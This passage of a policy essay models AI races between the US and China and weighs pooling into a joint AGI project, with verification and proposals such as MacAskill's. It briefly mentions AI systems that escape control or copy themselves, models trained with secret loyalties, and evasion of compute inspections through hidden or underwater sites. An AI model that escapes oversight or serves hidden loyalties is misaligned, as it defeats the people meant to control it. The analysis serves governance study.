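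The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It assumes the payoffs of a trust dilemma and says they hold if there is a "non-negligible probability" that development leads to any of the three disasters. But a small risk produces a trust dilemma only if disaster is far worse than victory is good. If victory is worth 1, disaster −1 and a mutual halt 0, then at a combined risk of 10%, a state that breaks the halt can expect 0.8, much more than the 0 it would get by keeping it.

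If the trust dilemma is the right model, verification can be imperfect, since with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs a state does better by cooperating whenever the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine. They think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical means. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think this trade-off would be milder for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because its enormous training centres would stand out from civilian uses. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

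This problem is harder for a joint project than for a halt, because partners in a shared laboratory see how the system works, while inspectors of a halt need to know only that nobody is building one.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues work out when a shared catastrophe would deter two states that can each race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses accepts none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, although no survey gave that figure for a race. The other inputs are how far ahead the leader is in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from a catastrophe, and the uncertainty of the technology, which determines how often the weaker state wins. The harm from a catastrophe is the same as D in this report, because they also set the value of a safe win at 1.

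Racing gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. In the low-uncertainty version of the model, a state with an even chance of winning increases that chance to 82% if it races while its rival pauses.

The model's inputs determine which of four situations, called worlds, the two states are in. Under preemption, both race. Under trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Under subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Under safe harmony, both pause. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with low uncertainty in which the loser gets nothing. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the others give the values of D that produce each world.

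| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Both states are more willing to pause when a catastrophe would be worse, whereas Tan finds the opposite. But if the states are equally matched, a catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before each would pause without trusting the other. A wide lead lowers this threshold, because a leader that will probably win anyway gains little by taking risks. A modest lead makes a forced race more likely than parity does, because the laggard has more to gain from cutting corners.

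A pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or the uncertainty is greater. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, equally matched states can sustain a pause once D is above 0.8, rather than 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins. It also makes a pause much less dependent on trust, because each state would pause whatever the other did once D passed 2.2, rather than 8.9.

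A more dangerous race makes an agreement to pause more attractive, but it also leaves a state worse off if it pauses and its partner keeps racing. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, equally matched states could agree to pause with D as low as 0.6. Neither would pause alone, though, unless D was above 21, because in this model a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so it would be more likely to overtake a rival that paused.

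Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and 61% of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. Both polls measured public concern in 2023, so they don't show that governments have become more worried since. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, acknowledges that spending and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. The essay argues that a moratorium can be in a state's interest but doesn't claim that one is likely.

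Pooling may have the most to offer in the world of subversion. In the bottom row of the table, where D is 2, the model's formulas imply that the leader can expect 0.51 from pausing while the laggard races, and the laggard can expect 0.21. If a joint project were as safe as a pause, the two could divide a prize worth 1, enough to make both better off. Both could still gain at any joint risk below about 5.7%. A pause gives the laggard only a 12% chance of winning, so it races. A share of 30% would give it more than it can expect from racing, and the leader would keep 70%. This assumes that the two governments can divide what they want from victory, and that neither leaves the project later.

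### One decision or many

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two equally matched countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Whatever they choose, exactly one country builds AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of building AGI is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c from the extra danger.

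The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If the loss exceeds this gain, the countries are in a coordination game, where both staying at the baseline is stable.

Suppose A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2. It accelerates if c is 0.1, but if c is 0.3 it stays at the baseline as long as it expects the other country to do the same. So a shared danger can deter acceleration in this model, but only between countries that trust each other.

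If the other country has already accelerated, staying at the baseline is worth 0.3 − c and accelerating is worth 0.5 − c. The cost cancels, as it does in Tan's model, so the country accelerates however large c is. This result depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration already brings the full danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. The second country would stay at the baseline if its own acceleration added more than 0.2 to its expected loss.

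In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI brings some return from ordinary AI products, and if one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. To see how this helps, suppose the gain is still 0.2 and c is 0.1, so both countries would accelerate if they chose only once. In each round before AGI, a country earns 0.05 if both stay at the baseline, 0.03 if both accelerate, and 0.06 if it accelerates alone.

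If each country had to commit to one pace until the end, both would accelerate. If they can punish each other for accelerating, both stay at the baseline as long as AGI has less than about a 52% chance of arriving in each round. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for punishment to matter. This result depends heavily on the ordinary returns, so a country that loses business by slowing down would be harder to hold to the agreement.

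Cooperation is therefore weakest near the finish, when the systems are most dangerous. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, but acknowledge that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee a time when punishment will no longer work, each has less reason to hold back before then, so cooperation may collapse earlier. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates.

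Tan expects a similar problem with monitoring. Reliable inspections would ease a race while both states were far from success, but a trailing state that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would combine monitoring with a share of the prize for the loser, so that the trailing state had less to fear from losing.

### Why the models disagree

The models mostly disagree because they compare different choices.

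| Model | The state's choice | What mutual cooperation brings | When a worse catastrophe deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Deploy first or second | Not an option | Never, if both states are equally careful |
| Katzke and Futerman | Develop superintelligence or refrain | Nobody builds it | When each state trusts the other |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | One state wins safely | With trust, or without it if D is high enough |
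| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerate or keep to the baseline | One state wins at the normal pace | When each state trusts the other |

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. The RAND countries choose before the race begins, while the states in the preemption model are already racing and take each other's acceleration for granted. Both results could be right, because shared danger could deter two states from starting a race but fail to stop them once each believed the other had started.

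The rival's intentions are therefore crucial. A reader commenting on an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI objects that the race is mostly an American idea and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. If so, the leader is not yet choosing between first and second place, and the shared risk doesn't cancel out of its decision. But if Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing, it will act as though the risk did cancel out, and Beijing may start racing in response.

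None of the models in the table compares racing with pooling, and a state's incentive to race depends on the alternative. Suppose two states are equally matched, any state that hurries runs a 15% risk, D is 3, and the loser gets nothing. A state that breaks a permanent halt can expect 0.40 instead of 0, so it cheats. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause gives each state an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.50, while racing against a paused rival is worth only 0.33, so the same state would keep the agreement.

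A half share in a joint project would be worth as much as the pause only if the project carried no risk. If pooling halves the risk to 7.5%, each partner's half share is worth 0.24, less than the 0.40 from leaving and building alone. The project would have to reduce the risk to below about 3% to make leaving unattractive. That requirement is less strict if the partner left behind can keep competing. If that partner would still finish first one time in five, leaving is worth only 0.23, slightly less than staying in a project that halves the risk.

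## Would a joint project be safer than the leader's own?

The earlier calculations assumed that the joint risk, j, would be well below the race risk, r. It might not be, because two governments that distrust each other would have to run a very dangerous laboratory together.

### Time, researchers and computing power

The largest gain comes from no longer having to meet a deadline set by a rival. If alignment is of middling difficulty (T = 6), having twelve months for safety work instead of three cuts the risk from 61% to 14%. The extra months may be even more valuable if they come late. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, counts the ability to pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion as a major benefit. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project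 to develop AGI*, explains that far more labour will be available for safety work once AI systems can do research themselves, so developers should want as much time as possible after that point. A race takes away these months in particular, because a small delay at that stage could lose a state its lead.

A joint project would still have deadlines. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside a single project may race each other. Governments that had promised new medicines and economic growth would also want results.

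Pooling also brings together two sets of safety researchers. If this made each month of work 50% more productive, the joint risk at T = 6 would fall from 14% to 5%. A 50% gain is probably generous, since researchers have to do some of the work in sequence and a second team may only repeat what the first has done.

Extra computing power is a more doubtful benefit. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes OpenSeek, a joint American and Chinese laboratory. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the laboratory, which could quickly build up the world's largest stock of computing power. That would allow more safety experiments, but it would also bring dangerous systems sooner. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and says he would gladly accept earlier AGI if the developers gained more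 power to stop and start. Accepting earlier AGI makes sense only if the partners do stop, because if they deployed after three months anyway, j would be no lower than r.

The Lawfare article also argues that leaks between the two countries' researchers would be an advantage in such a laboratory, because each idea adds to their shared knowledge. This seems right for safety. A team in a race may keep quiet about a dangerous flaw it finds, since a full description could reveal how its best model works. In a joint project, the team can tell everyone who needs to know.

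### Inspection from inside

States with separate projects can check each other only from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this: security features in AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The first three have to show what a data centre is doing without exposing models, data or code. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until researchers solve many open problems.

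Partners in a joint project would have much less to hide from each other, and their engineers could read the code and repeat the tests. They would still have to trust the hardware, which for China might mean trusting American-designed chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that with serious effort, states could verify AI development in data centres within a few years, partly by building a data centre that both sides had checked. A joint project would need something similar from the start.

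Inspection from inside also makes it practical to require both governments' approval before deployment. Each government should keep its own reviewers, so that their mistakes are as independent as possible.

### Slow management, leaks and struggles for control

When MacAskill compares an international project with an American one, the first drawback he lists is bureaucracy, and he warns that incompetence could itself lead to an AI takeover. At T = 6, a joint project that wasted half of its twelve months would carry a 37% risk. It would have to waste three-quarters of them to be as dangerous as the race. But a leader far enough ahead to spend nine months on safety by itself would face a risk of only 22%, so pooling would make it less safe if the project wasted more than a quarter of its time. Bad management is therefore a much stronger objection to pooling for a state with a long lead than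 for one in a close race.

Slow joint decisions matter most in an emergency, for example if a system starts copying itself and two governments have to agree on a response. A sensible rule would let either partner stop work at once but require both to agree before it restarts. A deadlock would then pause the project, which loses time but is usually safe. However, a partner could also threaten to stop the project to win an unrelated argument.

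According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a determined state could try to steal a model by simultaneously recruiting agents at every level of a project, hacking its computers, planting hardware flaws through suppliers and analysing the building's electromagnetic emissions. If that state were a partner in a joint project, some of its citizens would already be authorised to enter the building.

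The chance of a leak also rises with the number of people who have access to the model. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, a project with 1,000 people would face a 10% chance of a leak that year, and one with 5,000 would face a 39% chance. Two separate projects with 2,500 people each would face the same 39% chance between them, so merging them wouldn't make a leak more likely unless it added staff. But each leak would be worse, because the thief would get the combined work of both countries. The leader would have less to fear from theft by its main rival, which would already have access, but more to fear from theft by anyone else.

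Members might also fight for control of the project. One could train the system to secretly obey that member, which researchers call a secret loyalty. Forethought argues in an earlier essay that a secret loyalty would be easier to hide in a single Western project, because fewer independent experts could expose it. A project shared by rivals is better protected because Chinese and American engineers would each be looking for loyalties to the other country, although each side would also have a strong motive to install its own.

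MacAskill would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, so that the United States could not take them over once it had AGI. He concedes that the United States might refuse. In a milder version, each member owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Either arrangement would help against an AI that had escaped control. But if a kill switch destroys all the chips, a member with a secret project could use it to disable the joint project and finish first.

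### One design or several

The earlier Forethought essay concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western AGI project would probably be worse than several. Competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety work and sell safer products, and government rules could curb most of the damage from their rivalry. A single project would lose that scrutiny, and its checks and balances would depend on policy instead of commercial survival, so its leaders could drop them more easily. The main risk the essay identifies is that such concentrated power could lead to a coup.

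Outside scrutiny has to be quite good to make several projects safer than one. Suppose each design has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a project's own reviewers catch half of these flaws. A single project then carries a 10% risk. If two projects each also catch half of the flaws the other missed, the risk from each design falls to 5%. But a flaw in either design would ruin everyone, so the combined risk is 9.75%, barely lower than with a single project. A single project could reduce its risk to 5% with a second review team as independent as a competitor would be. Such a team is hard to set up inside one organisation, but easier when two rival governments each appoint a team. Competitors in a real race would also hide their designs, which would prevent the scrutiny that makes several projects attractive.

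The essay also questions whether centralising Western development would do much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, largely because China would respond, perhaps by speeding up, trying harder to steal models, or blockading Taiwan. Western governments that had merged their projects to beat China would also find it harder to justify a pause at the crucial moment. These objections mostly disappear if China is a full partner, but the objection about power gets stronger because no competing project would remain anywhere. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that the constitution of a single dominant project could be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

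### The Forethought proposal and China

Plans for international ownership of a dangerous technology go back at least to the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy. MacAskill has made an unusually detailed recent proposal, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips.

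Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). To exceed it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to ensure that its model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-members that kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

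Voting power would match ownership. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a deployment, but could not approve one without five of its eight partners. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders so that no single government could unlock them.

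MacAskill expects a joint project to restrain any one country's power more than a purely American project would, look more legitimate and share the benefits more widely. Its combined resources might also give it a longer lead. However, it would make decisions more slowly and have more actors to keep secure. It would be easier to set up than a project led by the United Nations and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less likely to include China. He admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

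China could join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as one. As an ordinary member, it would have little power. Even if China bought all of the 23% for sale, the United States and the other founders would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to outvote it on everything. China would also have to give up its own frontier training, and would get neither a kill switch nor a part of the encrypted models. Chinese leaders might see this as an American project with a Chinese investor. China would have no say that it could enforce, so the project would not be pooling between the leader and its closest rival.

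If China stayed outside, the effect on race risk would depend on how it reacted. Suppose the United States alone would have three months for safety work and a 61% risk at T = 6. If the coalition's extra talent and chips doubled that time, the risk would fall to 37%. If China felt threatened and sped up so much that only two months remained, the risk would rise to 72%. Both figures are well above the 14% for a joint project that includes China and uses all of its twelve months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar American-led project, says any such project should be peaceful, meaning that it should not alarm a state that sees advanced AI as a threat. But it compares only Western projects, all of which exclude China, the most important rival.

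MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. That amounts to a lower estimate of T, which weakens the case for pooling.

### Whose aims would the system serve?

A joint system has to serve governments that want different things. MacAskill's draft would forbid it from being loyal to any one country or person. That would rule out the worst result, but a powerful AI would still have to choose between its owners whenever their interests conflicted.

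The obvious solution is to give each owner's interests a fixed weight and have the system maximise the total. The economist John Harsanyi showed that this works when the owners share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that it can fail when they don't. They look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off, where each owner judges by its own beliefs. Such a system has to evaluate every action using each owner's own beliefs about the world. It also has to change the owners' priority over time:

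Priority of an owner ∝ initial weight × probability that its beliefs gave to what the system has since observed

Priority therefore moves towards the owner whose predictions prove right. Critch and Russell illustrate this with two people who will share a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, whatever its colour. If a robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

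Two governments might start with equal weight in a joint AI but disagree about alignment. Say the system will test its successor, and the leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the test will reveal a serious flaw, while the rival thinks the chance is only 20%. If a flaw appears, each government's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that result. The leader then has 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the rival has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, a split of 80% to 20%. A second test with the same odds and the same result would make the split 94% to 6%. If the first test finds no flaw, the rival gets 80% instead. Before the test, each government expects to hold 68% of the weight on average, so each may value its share more than a fixed half. That would make pooling easier for both to accept.

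The gain depends on what the owners want. If half a cake were worth 28 to both Alice and Bob, they would do better to split it than to take a bet worth 27. Governments that mainly want security and new medicines may be in this position. A partner that cares about being first has more to gain from the bet.

Betting on safety tests also creates a serious problem. A government that gains priority when a test finds nothing has a reason to make sure it finds nothing, and its engineers would be helping to run the test. This could raise j. To avoid this, the partners could fix their weights by treaty and give up the gain from betting, or let priority depend only on events unrelated to safety.

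A government that lost the bet might also walk out or try to seize the system. Critch and Russell note that their result helps only if the parties still honour the contract after it has settled their bets. They assume that each party knows what the other believes, and they leave out any control that the parties keep over the system afterwards. Both simplifications fit rival states poorly. They also call alignment with a single owner "already a very difficult" problem, and nobody could make an AI divide its loyalty correctly without first solving that problem. Agreement on aims still matters for safety, because governments that can't agree on what a joint system should do may go back to building separate ones.

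### Secret parallel projects

Whether a partner would gain by leaving a joint project depends on the defection thresholds set out earlier. A secret parallel project is more tempting than leaving, because the member keeps its share of the joint project while it tries to win alone. It could hide some chips when the partners first count them, or train a forbidden model in data centres that it is allowed to keep for narrower work. Its scientists in the joint laboratory could supply the methods, and perhaps a stolen model.

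Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on known chips, tracking new chips, and finding chips that a state has already hidden. They think the first two are manageable. Inspectors can stay in known data centres and, as a last resort, cut the power. New chips pass through a few companies, including ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, especially when the site is small.

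The table combines their findings with a new estimate of how long a hidden site would need to reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP. A site's size is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The estimate assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time.

| Size of hidden site (H100s) | Approximate power | What inspectors could look for | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
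|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A power supply and cooling plant that are hard to conceal | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 800 years |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is the only evidence for the 10 MW figure. Nobody was trying to hide the sites in that sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps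 a million would remain unaccounted for.

Hiding a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult but not impossible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a site would use about 130 MW, which a large naval reactor could supply, so a state might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train AI at that scale under the sea, though repairs would be extremely hard and the site would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost. A site in a mine would be easier to maintain.

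On these figures, inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP reasonably well, because only the largest and most conspicuous sites could exceed it within a year. Enforcement may become harder. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by a factor of ten, a site of 10,000 chips could do in ten months what now takes 100,000 chips. A secret project that began with a stolen model could skip most of the training.

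A secret AI project's staff may be easier to find than its chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers, and running sting operations that offer them work on fake secret projects. Spreading the chips over many small sites would make each site harder to find, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could reveal the project. Shared danger also helps detection, because the staff may themselves fear what they are building, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out.

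Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival keeps a secret project, which would deploy before the joint project, after three months of safety work. The joint risk at T = 6 would then rise from 14% to 23%. Good inspection could remove most of the increase. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a detection rate of about 90% for secret nuclear weapons programmes. If AI inspectors did as well and found nothing, the chance of a secret project would fall from 20% to about 2%, and the joint risk to 15%. With a detection rate of 50%, the joint risk would be 19%. AI inspectors would probably do worse than nuclear ones, since chips give off no radiation and have many innocent uses.

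Suspicion could raise the risk more than cheating itself. If the partners feared secret projects and deployed after six months instead of twelve, the joint risk would be 37% even if nobody cheated, and 42% if the chance of a secret project was 20%. Both are well below the 61% risk in a race.

When D is 1, a 20% chance of a secret Chinese project lowers the value of pooling with a half share from 0.30 to 0.12 for a leader in a close race. That is still better than going alone, which is worth −0.29. A leader with time for nine months of safety work should refuse to pool, because going alone is slightly safer for it and worth 0.40.

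## Could the leader reduce the risk without pooling?

Premise 5 of the argument is that pooling would reduce the risk more than any option that requires the leader to give up less. But a leader with a long enough lead can slow down near the end of development and use the time for safety work, without anyone's agreement. It could also ask the rival for something short of pooling, such as an agreed pace of development, a moratorium, or an exchange of alignment methods.

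### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner makes a well-known case for relying on a lead in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 forecast *Situational Awareness*. He argues that an American-led alliance of democracies needs a "healthy lead" over China, say two years, partly so that it can give up some of that lead if alignment proves hard. The alliance might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of only two months, he expects America to rush through the explosion for fear of China, with no margin for safety. He agrees that a close race is dangerous, and concludes that the leader should widen its lead.

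The table applies the earlier illustration, in which T is the difficulty of alignment in months, to a leader that spends its whole lead on safety. The six-month lead comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about that time.

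| Time spent on safety | Risk if T = 1 | Risk if T = 6 | Risk if T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14% | 72% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0.2% | 37% | 78% |
| 24 months | almost 0 | 2% | 37% |

A joint project with twelve months for safety would have a 14% risk at T = 6 and 61% at T = 24. A secure two-year lead is therefore safer than that project, and the leader keeps the whole prize. A six-month lead is a poor substitute for the project unless alignment is easy.

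Each month the leader spends on safety, though, reduces its military and economic advantage when it finishes. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. If the leader has to keep six months of its 24-month lead, it can spend 18 months on safety, which gives a risk of 5% at T = 6 and 47% at T = 24. If dominance takes a two-year lead, the leader has no time left for safety.

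The leader may also lose its lead. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to make adequate chips and build power stations faster than America. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their algorithms, or a finished model, and then overtake them by being less careful. Suppose the leader plans eighteen months of safety work, but there is a 50% chance that a theft after six months forces it to deploy immediately. At T = 6, its risk rises from 5% to 21%, not counting the chance that the rival finishes first.

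Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival that can't catch up might attack, and Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first. A leader that waits gives its rival more time to attack. If the rival had a 3% chance of attacking each month, the chance of an attack would be 6% over two months and 42% over eighteen.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once America is clearly going to win. China would agree to nonproliferation and safety rules, and in return America would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits. He thinks China would accept because it would have no better option. But a state with a decisive advantage could break such a promise without penalty, so China would have reason to act before the offer came. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the broader objection that his story of national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes.

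### When two developers would slow down by themselves

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty because a state that broke it could reach a decisive advantage within months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two developers would slow down out of self-interest, without being forced to. They model the developers as profit-maximising firms and only suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

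At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutions, advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

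A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Now take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. If both pace, they advance at speed g with no hazard, and their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing together therefore pays better if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Since the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective" hazard, the constant one that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. They find three regions:

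- **Only racing**, if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that breaks a pacing agreement gets at least as much as it would if both raced, which is more than pacing offers.
- **Both racing and pacing**, if it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Each firm does best by doing what the other does.
- **Only pacing**, if it is above (1 − g)α. A leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

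In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. On a scale where the leader's current rate of profit is 1, a leader slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing too, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Two level firms that both paced would each get 0.40. Pacing together would therefore leave both about 16% better off, but a loss of less than 2% from slowing down alone is enough to keep them racing.

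A leader that paces itself gives up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leader slows down and waits. The two then advance together, only as fast as safety progresses. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it keeps racing, so pacing has to start before capability gets that far.

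Faster safety research helps because firms that pace then give up less growth. With g at 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. This result is more hopeful than risk compensation, in which developers use a safety improvement to go faster. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race is still possible when the hazard is small enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

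Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far. The firms can then sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing, provided that both do better by pacing than by racing. But for some hazards in the middle region, two firms could do better still by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold, which is less safe than pacing.

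### Hidden progress

So far each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time, and earns profits and creates danger only after release. A firm can now race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. The rival will start racing when it finds out, but the first firm will still have its lead.

When the hazard is in the lowest region, pacing is impossible however quickly cheating is detected, and when it is in the highest, pacing works however long detection takes. In between, the longest delay that pacing can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard of 0.7, the formula implies that pacing fails once a cheat could secretly gain a lead that raises its profit by more than 10% over what it would earn with a level rival. At a hazard of 0.9, that threshold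 rises to 36%. More dangerous technology is therefore easier to pace, even when monitoring is slow.

States differ from these firms in ways that push in opposite directions. In a disaster, a firm in the model loses only its profits, while a government would lose its country, which favours pacing. A government may also mind its rival's progress almost as much as it values its own. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one stays at 1. Such rivals would gain little from racing together, so they could pace at much lower levels of danger, but pacing would depend on mutual trust over a wider range of danger levels.

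More importantly, competition in the model never ends, so a firm that falls behind stays in business and can punish a cheating rival by racing. If the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, the threat to race afterwards would not deter cheating.

### Amodei's plan and Plan A

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps to pace AI development, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to that of employees, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

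The evaluators address the problem of hidden progress. Fudenberg and Koh make the same suggestion, because a firm that reveals its unreleased models gives its rival less reason to fear that it is secretly racing ahead. But evaluators in American companies can't tell the US government what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. Until China joins, his plan would mainly let the United States use its lead for safety work. American companies now spend that time racing each other, and an agreement among them could free it. The plan would be hard to extend to China on the same terms, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium a developer that is behind slows down only after it has caught up, which Amodei's conditions are meant to prevent.

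Plan A offers China a tie. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction: a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains the main steps:

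1. The two states take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect.
3. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba remain separate and keep selling products.
4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at systems about as able as the best human minds, and use them under heavy guard to work on alignment.

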